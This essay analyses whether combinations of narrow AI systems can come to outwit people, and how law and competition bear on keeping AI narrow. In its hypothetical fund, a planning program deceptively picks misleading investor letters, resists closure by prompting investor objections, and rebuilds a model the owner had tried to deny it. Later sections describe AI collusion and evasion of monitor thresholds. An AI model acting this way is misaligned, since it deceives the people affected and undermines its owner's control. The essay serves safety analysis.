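An investment fund might use three narrow programs. A theorem prover takes a formal statement and returns a proof if it finds one. A market forecaster takes a description of a situation and returns probabilities for prices and the amount investors will withdraw. A text writer, trained only on financial letters, turns figures into letters to investors.

At first the fund's owner links the programs herself. She runs the forecaster, plans some trades, uses the prover to check that they can't break the fund's borrowing limit, and has the writer produce a letter explaining them. Together the programs help her do something none of them could do alone, but she chooses each step and carries each result from one program to another.

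She could use the programs to cheat her investors, for example by generating a hundred letters and sending the most misleading one. The programs would then have helped her outwit other people without outwitting her. She supplies the planning, the purpose and the knowledge of her situation, and the programs do nothing once she stops using them.

### Three specialists and a planning program

Now suppose she replaces herself with a program that runs the forecaster at eight, the prover at nine and the writer at ten every day. The combination still can't outwit anyone, because it will run the same sequence even on the day she announces that she is closing the fund.

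A planning program, by contrast, searches for the best sequence of calls to the specialist systems. Suppose its goal is to have as much money as possible in the fund at the end of the year. With three specialists, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten calls, even before counting the different inputs it could give them, and the program can compare their predicted results.

After a bad quarter, some investors are thinking of withdrawing their money. The planner runs the writer 1,000 times, uses the forecaster to predict how much money will stay in the fund after each letter, and sends the letter with the best prediction. Suppose one draft in 200 happens to leave out the bad quarter. A single draft then has a 0.5 per cent chance of being misleading in this way, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 drafts is misleading is

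$$1-(1-0.005)^{1000}\approx 0.993$$

If the forecaster correctly predicts that investors will stay when they don't hear about the bad quarter, the planner will send a letter that leaves it out. The prover could even confirm that every figure in the letter is correct. The programs would mislead investors without having been trained to deceive, just as the poker program Pluribus learned to bluff without being taught.

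The combined system becomes able to outwit people when the planner can choose among actions, predict how people will respond to each, and keep choosing in pursuit of a lasting goal. The forecaster and the writer already contained some information about investors, and the planner uses that information to get its result despite the investors.

The same search could work against the owner. If the planner's records include whether the fund is open, it will treat closure like any other event that reduces the balance. It might find that a letter urging investors to object makes closure less likely, and it could find this without representing itself as a program. But if nothing in its records represents the possibility that the owner will unplug the computer without warning, it will have no plan to prevent that.

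She could try to break the loop by giving the forecaster only past prices, so that it can't predict the effect of a letter. The planner might then send different letters to different investors, record who withdraws, and build its own model of how investors respond. Resetting the planner every night would erase that model, but the old letters and withdrawals would probably still be in the fund's files. If the planner can read those files, it could use them to rebuild the model.

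There may be no clear point at which such planning becomes dangerous. Drexler recognised in 2015 that working out how to achieve a goal is a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning.

### When the coordinator is already general

Many of today's combined systems use a language model as the planner. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a financial report. A coordinating agent has one agent search for news and company filings, has another extract the figures, passes them to a third that can run code, and combines the results. Together, the agents can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone.

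Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI might first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills, before any one agent has general ability. They call this hypothesis "patchwork AGI". They expect cost to encourage it, since using the most powerful model for every small job is wasteful when a cheaper specialist is good enough. Standard ways for agents to communicate, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, also help by supplying something like the common formats that Tooby thought a bundle would need.

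A network of narrow agents could become generally capable gradually, as agents add skills to it, or suddenly, if somebody introduces a much better coordinator. It might not need a coordinator, since agents could find each other through directories and buy the skills they lack.

The specialists could also include people. If the network set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow expert or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. This reverses the arrangement Bundy imagined, in which people direct a coalition of narrow machines.

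A patchwork would be hard to recognise because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across many subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) discusses the hypothesis and points out that verifying that each agent is safe does not ensure that the whole system is safe. For example, an evaluator who tested the fund's writer, forecaster and prover separately would never see the misleading letter.

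However, the patchwork hypothesis only partly supports the objection to savants. Its agents need only fall short of AGI, and many could be specialised versions of general models. Tomašev and colleagues are also describing a large future network, and they don't report that any existing network has become general.

Language-model agents that call specialist tools are even weaker evidence that narrow systems can become general together. The coordinating model learned about people in pretraining, so it could flatter and bargain without any tools. In the fund, it could write the misleading letter itself, without searching through 1,000 drafts. The tools mainly make it more accurate and give it more ways to act. These agents therefore show that a general system can become more capable by using narrow ones.

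Narrow tools offer an owner little protection when a general model coordinates them. Replacing a general-purpose forecaster with one trained only on prices, for example, won't make the coordinator less persuasive.

### Collusion

Narrow systems might also combine without their owners' permission. In their paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues think developers could be confident that a narrow system with no expertise in persuasion or hacking can't escape human control by itself. But if several narrow systems are agents that try to preserve themselves, those with complementary skills might collude. Nobody would have to program them to do this, because it would be a rational choice if it helped each of them achieve its goals more easily at people's expense.

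Collusion is a much smaller worry for the theorem prover than for a program that trades shares all day. To collude deliberately, a system needs a lasting goal, a way to discover that another system could help, and a way to coordinate with it. A prover that resets after each formal statement has none of these. A trading program has a lasting goal, and other programs in the market can observe its trades.

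Drexler argues that designers can easily prevent AI systems from colluding. They can use many systems with different knowledge and conflicting objectives, have each make a single decision without seeing what most of the others do, and ensure that collusion fails if even one system defects. Programs that don't adapt can't negotiate at all.

If ten critics check an answer and each has a 50 per cent chance of overlooking a deception, the chance that all ten overlook it is 1 in 1,024, provided their mistakes are independent. If the critics are identical copies that always make the same mistake, the chance is 50 per cent, the same as with a single critic.

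Tomašev and colleagues think the agents in a network might be instances of one underlying model, which would make cooperation easier. Bengio and colleagues consider collusion especially likely between instances of the same superintelligence, because they may share the same goals. Drexler's safeguards therefore require developers to pay for models that really differ, even though copying one model may be cheaper.

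Collusion doesn't always require negotiation. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. This is the best evidence here that narrow systems can act together against people's interests. But the algorithms colluded only over prices, the one thing they controlled, and they had to learn to do it from experience, which fixed programs that receive no information about each other's behaviour could not have done.

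### Keeping a combination narrow

The fund suggests conditions that would keep a combination narrow, although some are much better supported than others.

| Condition | What it would prevent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Every link carries only data from one technical field | Parts exchanging plans or information about people | Strong for formal statements, weak if any link carries ordinary text |
| No part keeps or can look up how people responded earlier | Learning to influence people by trial and error | Good in principle, but outside records are easy to overlook |
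| A person or a fixed sequence determines each step | Planning around people's opposition | Strong, provided that the person really makes the decision |
| The planner is itself narrow | Planning across many fields | Conjecture for work that involves people |
| The parts differ from each other | Collusion | Conjecture for highly capable systems that learn |
| Monitors watch the whole network | General ability emerging unnoticed | Conjecture |

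The conditions on interfaces and memory work best together. A strict interface limits what a planner can find out at one time, and resets prevent it from piecing together the rest over many days. Resets also make it harder for a goal to persist because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a system can pursue a goal only if something keeps track of it. But an owner who gives the planner the same goal every morning is keeping track of it for the planner.

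The condition on coordination becomes harder to maintain as the number of steps grows. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a network into compartments and sending requests between them through a slow, monitored gateway. An agent that runs code, for example, could not directly call one that holds data. They also want people to approve outputs before these affect the outside world, but warn that a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or send them more requests than they could check.

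The most important conjecture is that a planner can be narrow. Drexler treats dividing a task into smaller ones as a separate specialty. This is plausible in engineering, because a planner can divide an aircraft into wings, engines and cooling without knowing anything about the engineers. It is much less plausible for an investment fund, where planning well includes predicting what investors will do.

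Monitoring is also largely untested. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend keeping some thresholds secret. They acknowledge that many of their proposed measures still need development. Until somebody shows that such measures work, the fund's owner can be reasonably sure the combination is narrow only if she chooses each step herself or runs the same sequence every day.

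## Whether developers and governments would keep to narrow systems

An owner who chooses each step herself will be slower than a rival who lets a general system choose. If the fund's owner takes an hour to read her forecasts and plan her trades, and a competitor's language model does the same work in a minute, investors may move their money to the competitor. She might then buy the same model, even if her only complaint about her narrow programs was that she had to choose each step herself.

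### The competitive argument

If general systems do the same work better or more cheaply, customers will buy them, developers will build them, and people will abandon narrow systems. A customer who has to choose between the two kinds would compare their total costs per task:

$$c_N+f_N L\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_G+f_G L$$

Here $c$ is the price of a task, $f$ is the share of tasks that the system gets wrong, and $L$ is what a mistake costs the customer. $N$ and $G$ stand for narrow and general. Neither sum includes the chance that a machine will outwit people, because most of the harm would fall on people other than the customer. Customers could therefore each make a sensible choice and together still give up the safer kind of machine.

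The best-known argument of this type is about agency rather than breadth. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that powerful AI should work like Google Maps. The program calculates and displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost any software and leave out the acting. The writer Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that programmers won't leave it out for long.

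His first reason is that the person becomes a bottleneck. If people take up a share $h$ of the time a job takes, and the machine becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

If a person accounts for a fraction $h$ of the time a task takes, improving the machine can never make the whole task more than $1/h$ times faster. In high-speed share trading, for example, if a human supervisor accounts for half the time each decision takes, no improvement to the algorithm can make trading more than twice as fast. The pressure to remove the person grows as the machine improves. Suppose a machine spends nine hours on a design and an engineer spends one hour checking it. Leaving her out would save only a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes with her and just over five without her.

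In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run will get more out of the same resources. A medical trial that keeps directing patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate can be 50 per cent more efficient than one that divides them equally. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it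 is a tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time to benefit from its experiments.

This is a good argument against relying on machines that only give advice, and against keeping a person at every step. It is much weaker against savants, which can act on their own within narrow limits. A chess program that picks its own practice games gains the advantages Gwern describes but still only plays chess. A trading program can place orders all day without approval, even if its owner restricts it to a few kinds of order.

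A similar proof applies to generality, however. A general system can do whatever a narrow one does by calling it. If someone asks a language model for a chess move, the model can pass the position to a chess engine, return the engine's move and explain it. As long as the model picks the right tool and reports the result correctly, its answer can't be worse than the tool's, though it can be slower and more expensive to produce.

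Breadth also helps with jobs that have little training data. A developer can generate millions of chess games for a program to learn from, but there are no records of millions of people running an airline. For that job, a developer would have to train a system on many other things and hope that what it learned carried over.

So competition is more likely to turn narrow systems into components of general systems than to make them disappear. Their narrowness would then do little to protect an owner.

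### Where narrow systems still compete

Price is the main advantage of a narrow system. In November 2026 Microsoft AI released specialised models for coding, computer security and other tasks. Its *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) compares them with rivals' general models.

| Microsoft's model | General model | Quality, relative to the general model | Price, relative to the general model |
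|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Higher | Under 2% per task |
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | About equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Haiku 5.5 | About equal | 20% |

These are the seller's own figures, and the security result comes from a single benchmark. If the results are roughly right, a customer with routine work has little reason to pay for a general model.

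Whether 96 per cent of the quality is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose Opus 5.5 costs $1 per task and gets 90 per cent of tasks right, and MAI Code 2 costs 5 cents per task and gets 96 per cent as many right. The cheaper model saves 95 cents on each task but fails 3.6 more tasks in every hundred, so it is the better buy only if a failure costs less than about $26. A failure could easily cost less than that on a holiday photo site, but not in a bank's payment system.

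The calculation changes if the customer can recognise a failure and try again. MAI Code 2 would fail 13.6 per cent of the time in this example. If its failures were independent, allowing a second attempt would raise its success rate to about 98 per cent, at a total cost of 10 cents at most. A narrow system therefore competes best in fields where answers are easy to check.

Aguirre reports that AlphaFold, DeepMind's narrow system for predicting protein structure, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He also says that much narrower systems do extremely well at speech recognition, image generation, scientific modelling and games. Knowledge of contract law or French cookery wouldn't help these systems or a weather model much.

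Gwern uses the history of chess to show that people get in the way, but it also shows that breadth can be worthless. A grandmaster is far more general than a chess engine, and for some years that breadth helped teams that paired the two. Once the engine was good enough, the grandmaster's general intelligence contributed little except mistakes. In a field with fixed rules, there is nothing to gain from replacing a specialist system with a general one.

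Driving is different, although it looks like a narrow task. Aguirre points out that fairly small AI systems can drive with fair reliability, but that the reliability people demand of a car takes extensive knowledge of the real world. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road will brake because a child may follow it, while a program that only detects obstacles would treat the ball as a small obstacle. So the last few per cent of performance may need broad knowledge even when the rest doesn't, and customers pay for that extra performance in dangerous work.

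General models have become strong at mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* reports that Microsoft's general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 97 per cent on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. It also writes software and holds conversations. A high score in a school competition is weak evidence of ability in research, where specialised theorem provers have an advantage because a computer can check their proofs. But a general model that learns to write proofs in the same formal language can use the same checker. Mathematics would be one of the safest fields for a savant, but customers may have little reason to buy one.

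Even where specialised systems outcompete general ones, they may not be savants. Aguirre expects that a developer with a fixed computing budget might spend half on general pretraining and half on a few chosen tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman at those tasks and have nearly human general intelligence. He also notes that companies already distil small, specialised models from large ones because the small ones are cheaper to run. Both methods start with a general model, so the result may keep much of that model's information about people.

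A system's speciality also matters more than its price. Two of the specialised products in the table write software and one deals with computer security. Competition may well preserve specialised systems, but the profitable specialities include programming and hacking, which are among the last skills a cautious designer would give a savant.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Before Microsoft proposed a capability limit, its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the computation it could use to train a model, Fortune (2025) reported. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the magazine. The two companies renegotiated, the restriction ended, and in November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to build superintelligence. This is only one case, and the limit was part of a commercial deal,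 but it shows that a company may not keep to such a limit when it holds back its work.

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, presents Microsoft's programme as a safer alternative to the usual goal, with systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on autonomy. He argues that every laboratory and government would have to contain a self-improving superintelligence for ever, and says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how they could do this. He thinks separate superintelligences for different fields would pose less severe problems. He rejects talk of a race to AGI, but Axios (2025), in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, interpreted the announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in one.

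He names three applications, which differ greatly in how narrow they could be. Clean energy includes materials, batteries and fusion, and much of that work resembles designing aircraft. Medicine is harder to confine. The third is an AI companion for everyone that helps people learn, get things done and feel supported, but pushes back when this is in their interest. Such a companion needs broad knowledge and a detailed model of its user, so it is close to the opposite of a savant.

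Suleyman's main evidence comes from medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors got at most about 20 per cent right and ordered many more expensive tests. The figures come from Microsoft, and published cases are tidier than those doctors see in practice. MAI-DxO is also an "orchestrator", a program that coordinates other models, so although its field is narrow, the breadth of the whole system depends on those models.

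By late 2026 Microsoft had released both general and specialised products. The Free Press Journal lists the seven models Microsoft announced at its Build conference that year. Several do narrow jobs, such as transcribing speech in 43 languages or generating voices in 15. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is a general model. Microsoft tested it in 1,350 blind comparisons of conversations on a wide range of tasks, and says users preferred its answers to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

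The medical part of the programme has gone more slowly. Microsoft was working with the Mayo Clinic on a model that would analyse medical records to help doctors diagnose illness early and choose treatments, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Microsoft кинула виклик конкурентам*. The clinic would own the model, and other hospitals could get access later. The same article describes a service that trains models on a company's internal documents. An early version for Excel reportedly matched GPT-5.4's accuracy and worked ten times faster. This is specialisation in Suleyman's sense, but a company's internal documents contain a lot of information about its employees.

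At the same conference, Suleyman predicted that the computation used to train leading models would grow another thousandfold in the next few years, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft AI CEO outlines hopes to build "humanist superintelligence"*. Microsoft also has a business reason to want general models of its own. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* points out that rival suppliers want their models to run more and more of the work inside other companies' software. With only specialised models, Microsoft could end up depending on a competitor's general model to coordinate its products.

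In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the company rejects the race for a general-purpose superintelligence that could get round its safeguards, and accepts that its models may be less general, autonomous or capable as a result. Few large developers have come so close to endorsing narrow systems. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), Microsoft had not yet used the code in training and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

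Most of the reported rules, however, are about conduct. A model must accept correction and shutdown, stay within its authorised scope, and fail at a task rather than break a rule. Microsoft also bars models from communicating with each other in ways people can't understand. These rules would be valuable if the training worked. But a savant is supposed to protect people even when training fails, and a general model that has learned to accept shutdown may still have the abilities it would need to resist.

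Suleyman concedes that developers of less safe superintelligence might move faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem. Suppose, for example, that two companies each earn 10 by selling narrow systems. If one switches to general systems, it earns 15 and the other earns 4. If both switch, the extra expense and danger leave them with 7 each. Whatever the other does, each company does better by switching, so both switch and end up with 7 instead of 10. In an interview with Reuters, which The Indian Express carried as *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, Suleyman called for laboratories to coordinate after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

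Coordination to keep AI narrow would have to overcome demand for more agentic systems as well as rivalry. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that laboratories make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Microsoft's November announcement fits this explanation, since it promotes prices low enough for customers to run agents day and night.

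### Defining narrowness in law

A law could change the companies' incentives, but lawmakers would first have to decide which systems count as narrow. Aguirre proposes using both the amount of computation that went into a system, which is fairly easy to measure, and the system's properties, which are closer to what matters.

Computation is measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. Aguirre would require developers to report any model that uses more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total or runs faster than $10^{18}$ FLOP per second. Governments would prohibit anything above $10^{27}$ FLOP or $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, with room to adjust the limits. A cluster of roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about $10^{18}$ FLOP per second, would take nearly four months to reach the reporting threshold for total FLOP and about 32 years to reach the cap. An American executive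 order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to register models above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

Aguirre's risk tiers depend on how many of three things a system is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Tier | Which systems | Required before training | Required before release |
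|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

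A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, can do tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and is good at learning new ones. Aguirre's examples are GPT-4 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play different games. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators are not general in this sense. A system has strong intelligence if it performs as well as human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

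A large biology model trained with $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP on genetic data might predict the effects of mutations better than any expert and run only when someone queries it. Its developer would have to report it because its training used so much computation, but it would belong in RT-1 because it is strong only in intelligence. If it specialised in viruses, Aguirre would probably move it to a higher tier, even though it is narrow and passive. He recognises that a narrow system can be dangerous because of what people might do with it.

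A small chatbot trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP might have ordinary ability in most subjects and be as persuasive as a professional fundraiser. Its developer wouldn't have to report it. It would also belong in RT-1, because it is strong in generality but not in intelligence, where it reaches expert level only in persuasion. The law would treat it much like the biology model, although only the chatbot could talk its owner out of switching it off. If the owner turned it into an agent, it might move up to RT-2.

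The tiers classify existing systems in similarly odd ways. GPT-4 and AlphaFold both belong in RT-1, while MuZero needs registration and audits because it is strong in two properties, although it only plays games. Aguirre designed the tiers to track risk in general, and they may do that well enough. But a law meant to prevent machines from outwitting people would need a separate test for persuasion, deception and planning, and evaluators can't easily prove that a system lacks those abilities.

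Aguirre's way of counting computation is more useful for savants. The total for an output includes every computation that could have affected it, so if a developer distils a specialist from a general model, the specialist's total includes the general model's training. If training the general model took $9\times10^{26}$ FLOP and training the specialist took $2\times10^{26}$, the total would exceed the cap, and a company couldn't avoid the cap by selling only the specialist.

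The same rule covers combinations of narrow systems. A thousand specialists trained with $2\times10^{24}$ FLOP each would all fall below the reporting threshold, but if they all contributed to one answer, the total would be $2\times10^{27}$ FLOP, twice the cap. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so a program's computation would not be counted if an owner reworked its results herself before giving them to another program. That matches the difference between the fund's owner and her planning program. But a company could exploit this exception by hiring clerks to make changes that look significant.

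Legal liability would address the competitive argument more directly. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that are strong in all three properties, so developers would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of narrow systems could avoid this by showing that their systems had a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. Suppose a general system causes $1 million of harm once in every 100,000 tasks. Liability would add $10 to the average cost of a task, far more than the 95-cent difference between the two coding models. But no company could pay for a permanent loss of human control, and perhaps nobody would be left to sue, so Aguirre also wants regulation and a cap.

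The cap would weaken with time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation image-recognition systems needed to reach the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If this also held for the most capable systems, then after five years developers could match a $10^{27}$ FLOP model with about $10^{25}$ FLOP. Governments would have to lower the cap a hundredfold to keep it equally strict. Eventually the cap would cover hardware that ordinary businesses own, and Aguirre accepts that computation might then become nearly useless as a measure.

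Enforcement looks easier for now, because a handful of companies make the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Chips could contain a secret key and stop working unless they regularly receive permission. A regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its signed replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than about 150 kilometres away. A regulator could use these methods to check where a computer is and how much it has calculated, but not whether it was learning about proteins or people.

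Existing law does less than Aguirre proposes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI, but he objects that it doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, exempts military systems and is hard to enforce against American companies. The Act also took about three and a half years to become law after it was proposed. Aguirre endorses a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would put all of the most advanced AI development under one international body, though he expects it to need even more political will than his own plan.

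### Whether governments would hold the line

Any cap would have to bind the United States and China, and Aguirre thinks each must first decide for its own reasons not to build superintelligence. He argues that both have such reasons because the winner of the race would lose control of the machine and gain nothing. If both governments believed this, an agreement would be fairly easy to keep. But a government that saw even a modest chance of controlling a superintelligence might be tempted to cheat, especially if it suspected the other of doing so.

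As an encouraging precedent, Aguirre points out that no army has built a force of cloned or genetically engineered "supersoldiers", though it is probably technically possible. But armies chose not to build one, and he admits that efforts to prevent great powers from developing technology they strongly want have a poor record. Cloned soldiers would also take nearly two decades to grow up, while a general AI system can earn money as soon as its developer releases it.

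Public opinion might strengthen governments' resolve. Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities want slower, more careful development and do not want AI that is smarter than people and replaces them. The summary of his essay gives no sample sizes or question wording. The wording matters a great deal, because few people would say they want a machine to replace them, but many more might say they want one that could find a cure for their illness. Microsoft's blind comparisons measured which answers people liked, but did not test whether they would accept a worse answer from a safer machine.

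Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* quotes a manifesto from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which counts preventable deaths caused by slowing AI as a form of murder. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without AGI and that this is a real drawback, but argues that people can build AGI later and can't undo it if it goes wrong. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that the language models of the time were enough for 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth.

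Aguirre's answer is a persuasive reason to delay superintelligence, but it does little to support building only savants. Webb was thinking of GPT-4 and Claude, which are general models. Aguirre's plan would also allow general systems at about human level, and Microsoft's programme includes an AI companion for everyone. A government that allowed only savants would have to go further than Aguirre or Microsoft and take away chatbots that people already use to write letters, study for exams and ask about their health.

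## Catastrophes that require no outwitting

A government that allowed only savants would not prevent every catastrophe, because some don't require a machine to outwit anyone. A malicious person could use a savant to design a weapon, and a savant controlling something dangerous could make a terrible mistake. Sotos thinks malicious use is such a serious threat that superintelligence is at most a secondary concern.

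### Sotos's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. An intelligence can harm people only through the things it operates, such as weapons, laboratories, computer networks or words. Sotos calls the intelligence a central system and these things peripheral systems.
2. Peripheral systems that could end civilisation already exist, and people control them.
3. A person working with a savant could use them to do the same harm as a superintelligence, and could do it sooner.
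4. Savants make some of these systems easier to use, so more and more people will be able to use them.
5. Preventing superintelligence therefore removes only part of the risk, and perhaps a small part.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he was able to have a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos points out that he could not have done so in Switzerland.

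For the third step, Sotos takes a story from Bostrom in which a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malicious people wouldn't need to be tricked. They could design the microbe with a savant and make it in their own laboratory. They would supply everything the savant lacks, such as a plan, a cover story for suppliers and a sense of what would make the police suspicious, so withholding those abilities from the machine gives no protection against them.

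Sotos also argues that savants must come first, since a superintelligence has to excel at biology along with everything else. That doesn't follow, because a general system could acquire its skill in biology alongside its other skills, without anyone building a separate savant. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that Claude, a general model, has independently designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests.

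### How much of the risk would remain

Sotos also gives a way to calculate the risk. Suppose $N$ people or machines are able to end civilisation, and each has a probability $P$ of doing so in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for $y$ years is $(1-P)^{Ny}$. Its median lifetime, the time after which that chance has fallen to one half, is

$$L=\frac{\ln 0.5}{N\,\ln(1-P)}\approx\frac{0.69}{NP}$$

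If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one in a million chance per year of ending civilization, civilization's median lifetime is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens it by only 28 days. If there are 30,000 biologists to begin with, adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

These losses are tiny because the calculation treats the superintelligence as no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a much more dangerous machine, with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he counts as 50,000 biologists. The table shows his formula's results for this machine.

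| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime without the machine | Median lifetime with it | Machine's share of the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years | 94% |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years | 63% |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 22% |

So a superintelligence this dangerous would be unimportant only if very many people could already end civilisation. Sotos gets the figure of 180,000 by counting everyone who published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He acknowledges that knowledge may not be enough without money, and that only 2,755 people and families had $1 billion in 2021.

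The larger figure looks too high. With 180,000 people each having a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe every year since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting until 2026. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low for people who really have the ability, which would make our survival even more surprising. Publishing five articles on genetics is probably poor evidence of that ability.

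The assumption that everyone has the same $P$ matters less than it seems. Sotos shows that a person with three times the usual chance can be counted as three people, as long as nobody's chance exceeds about 10 per cent a year. The assumption of independence is more doubtful, because one published method could raise thousands of people's chances in the same week. A superintelligence could also change people's chances, by helping malicious people or catching them.

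A savant policy might increase $N$. Suppose it prevents the murderous machine, but developers who can no longer build general systems fund biological savants instead, and the number of capable people rises from 3,000 to 30,000. The policy then removes a yearly risk of 5 per cent but adds one of 2.7 per cent, which cancels more than half the benefit. A government that encourages savants would therefore also need to control who can use the dangerous ones.

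### Misuse of narrow scientific models

A drug-discovery program shows how easily people can turn a narrow system to a harmful purpose. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the organisers of an arms-control conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about misuse. Fabio Urbina and colleagues then changed software that normally penalised toxic molecules to reward them instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be more toxic. The researchers said they had never thought about the possibility of misuse before.

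Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply to the experiment, objects that the world already has enough chemical weapons. That is a fair point, since a list of new poisons is of little use to somebody who can't make the old ones. But the software was not harder to misuse because it lacked a model of people and plans of its own.

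Biological models could do more damage, because a disease can spread. In March 2025 a committee of the US National Academies judged that the available tools could design toxins, but that these would probably have only local effects (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). The tools had limited ability to modify existing viruses and bacteria, and none could design a completely new virus. Producing the designs in a laboratory also remained a significant barrier.

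Part of that assessment is already out of date. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used models trained on genetic data to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. These viruses do not infect people, and the researchers based them on a known virus. As of September 2026, nobody had published a case of a new human pathogen designed by AI working in laboratory tests. NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools in its spring 2026 survey.

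Some existing tools are already worrying. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools, which placed 13 in its highest category of concern and found that another 15 needed a closer look. Chan and colleagues report that about 62 per cent of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so anyone can download and alter them. Safeguards for specialised biological and chemical tools also tend to lag behind those for general systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A policy that treats narrow systems as safe could widen this gap.

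Sotos's fourth step requires that many people be able to use such tools, and it is less clear that they could. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that users often need expertise in both biology and computing to choose a tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its results. General systems can supply some of that expertise. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents built on language models and found that the agents could select biological tools and begin to use them.

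This counts in favour of the savant proposal. If amateurs can use biological savants only with the help of general systems, a government that banned general systems would also limit how many people could misuse savants. Sotos treats the two risks as separate and adds them together, but removing one may reduce the other.

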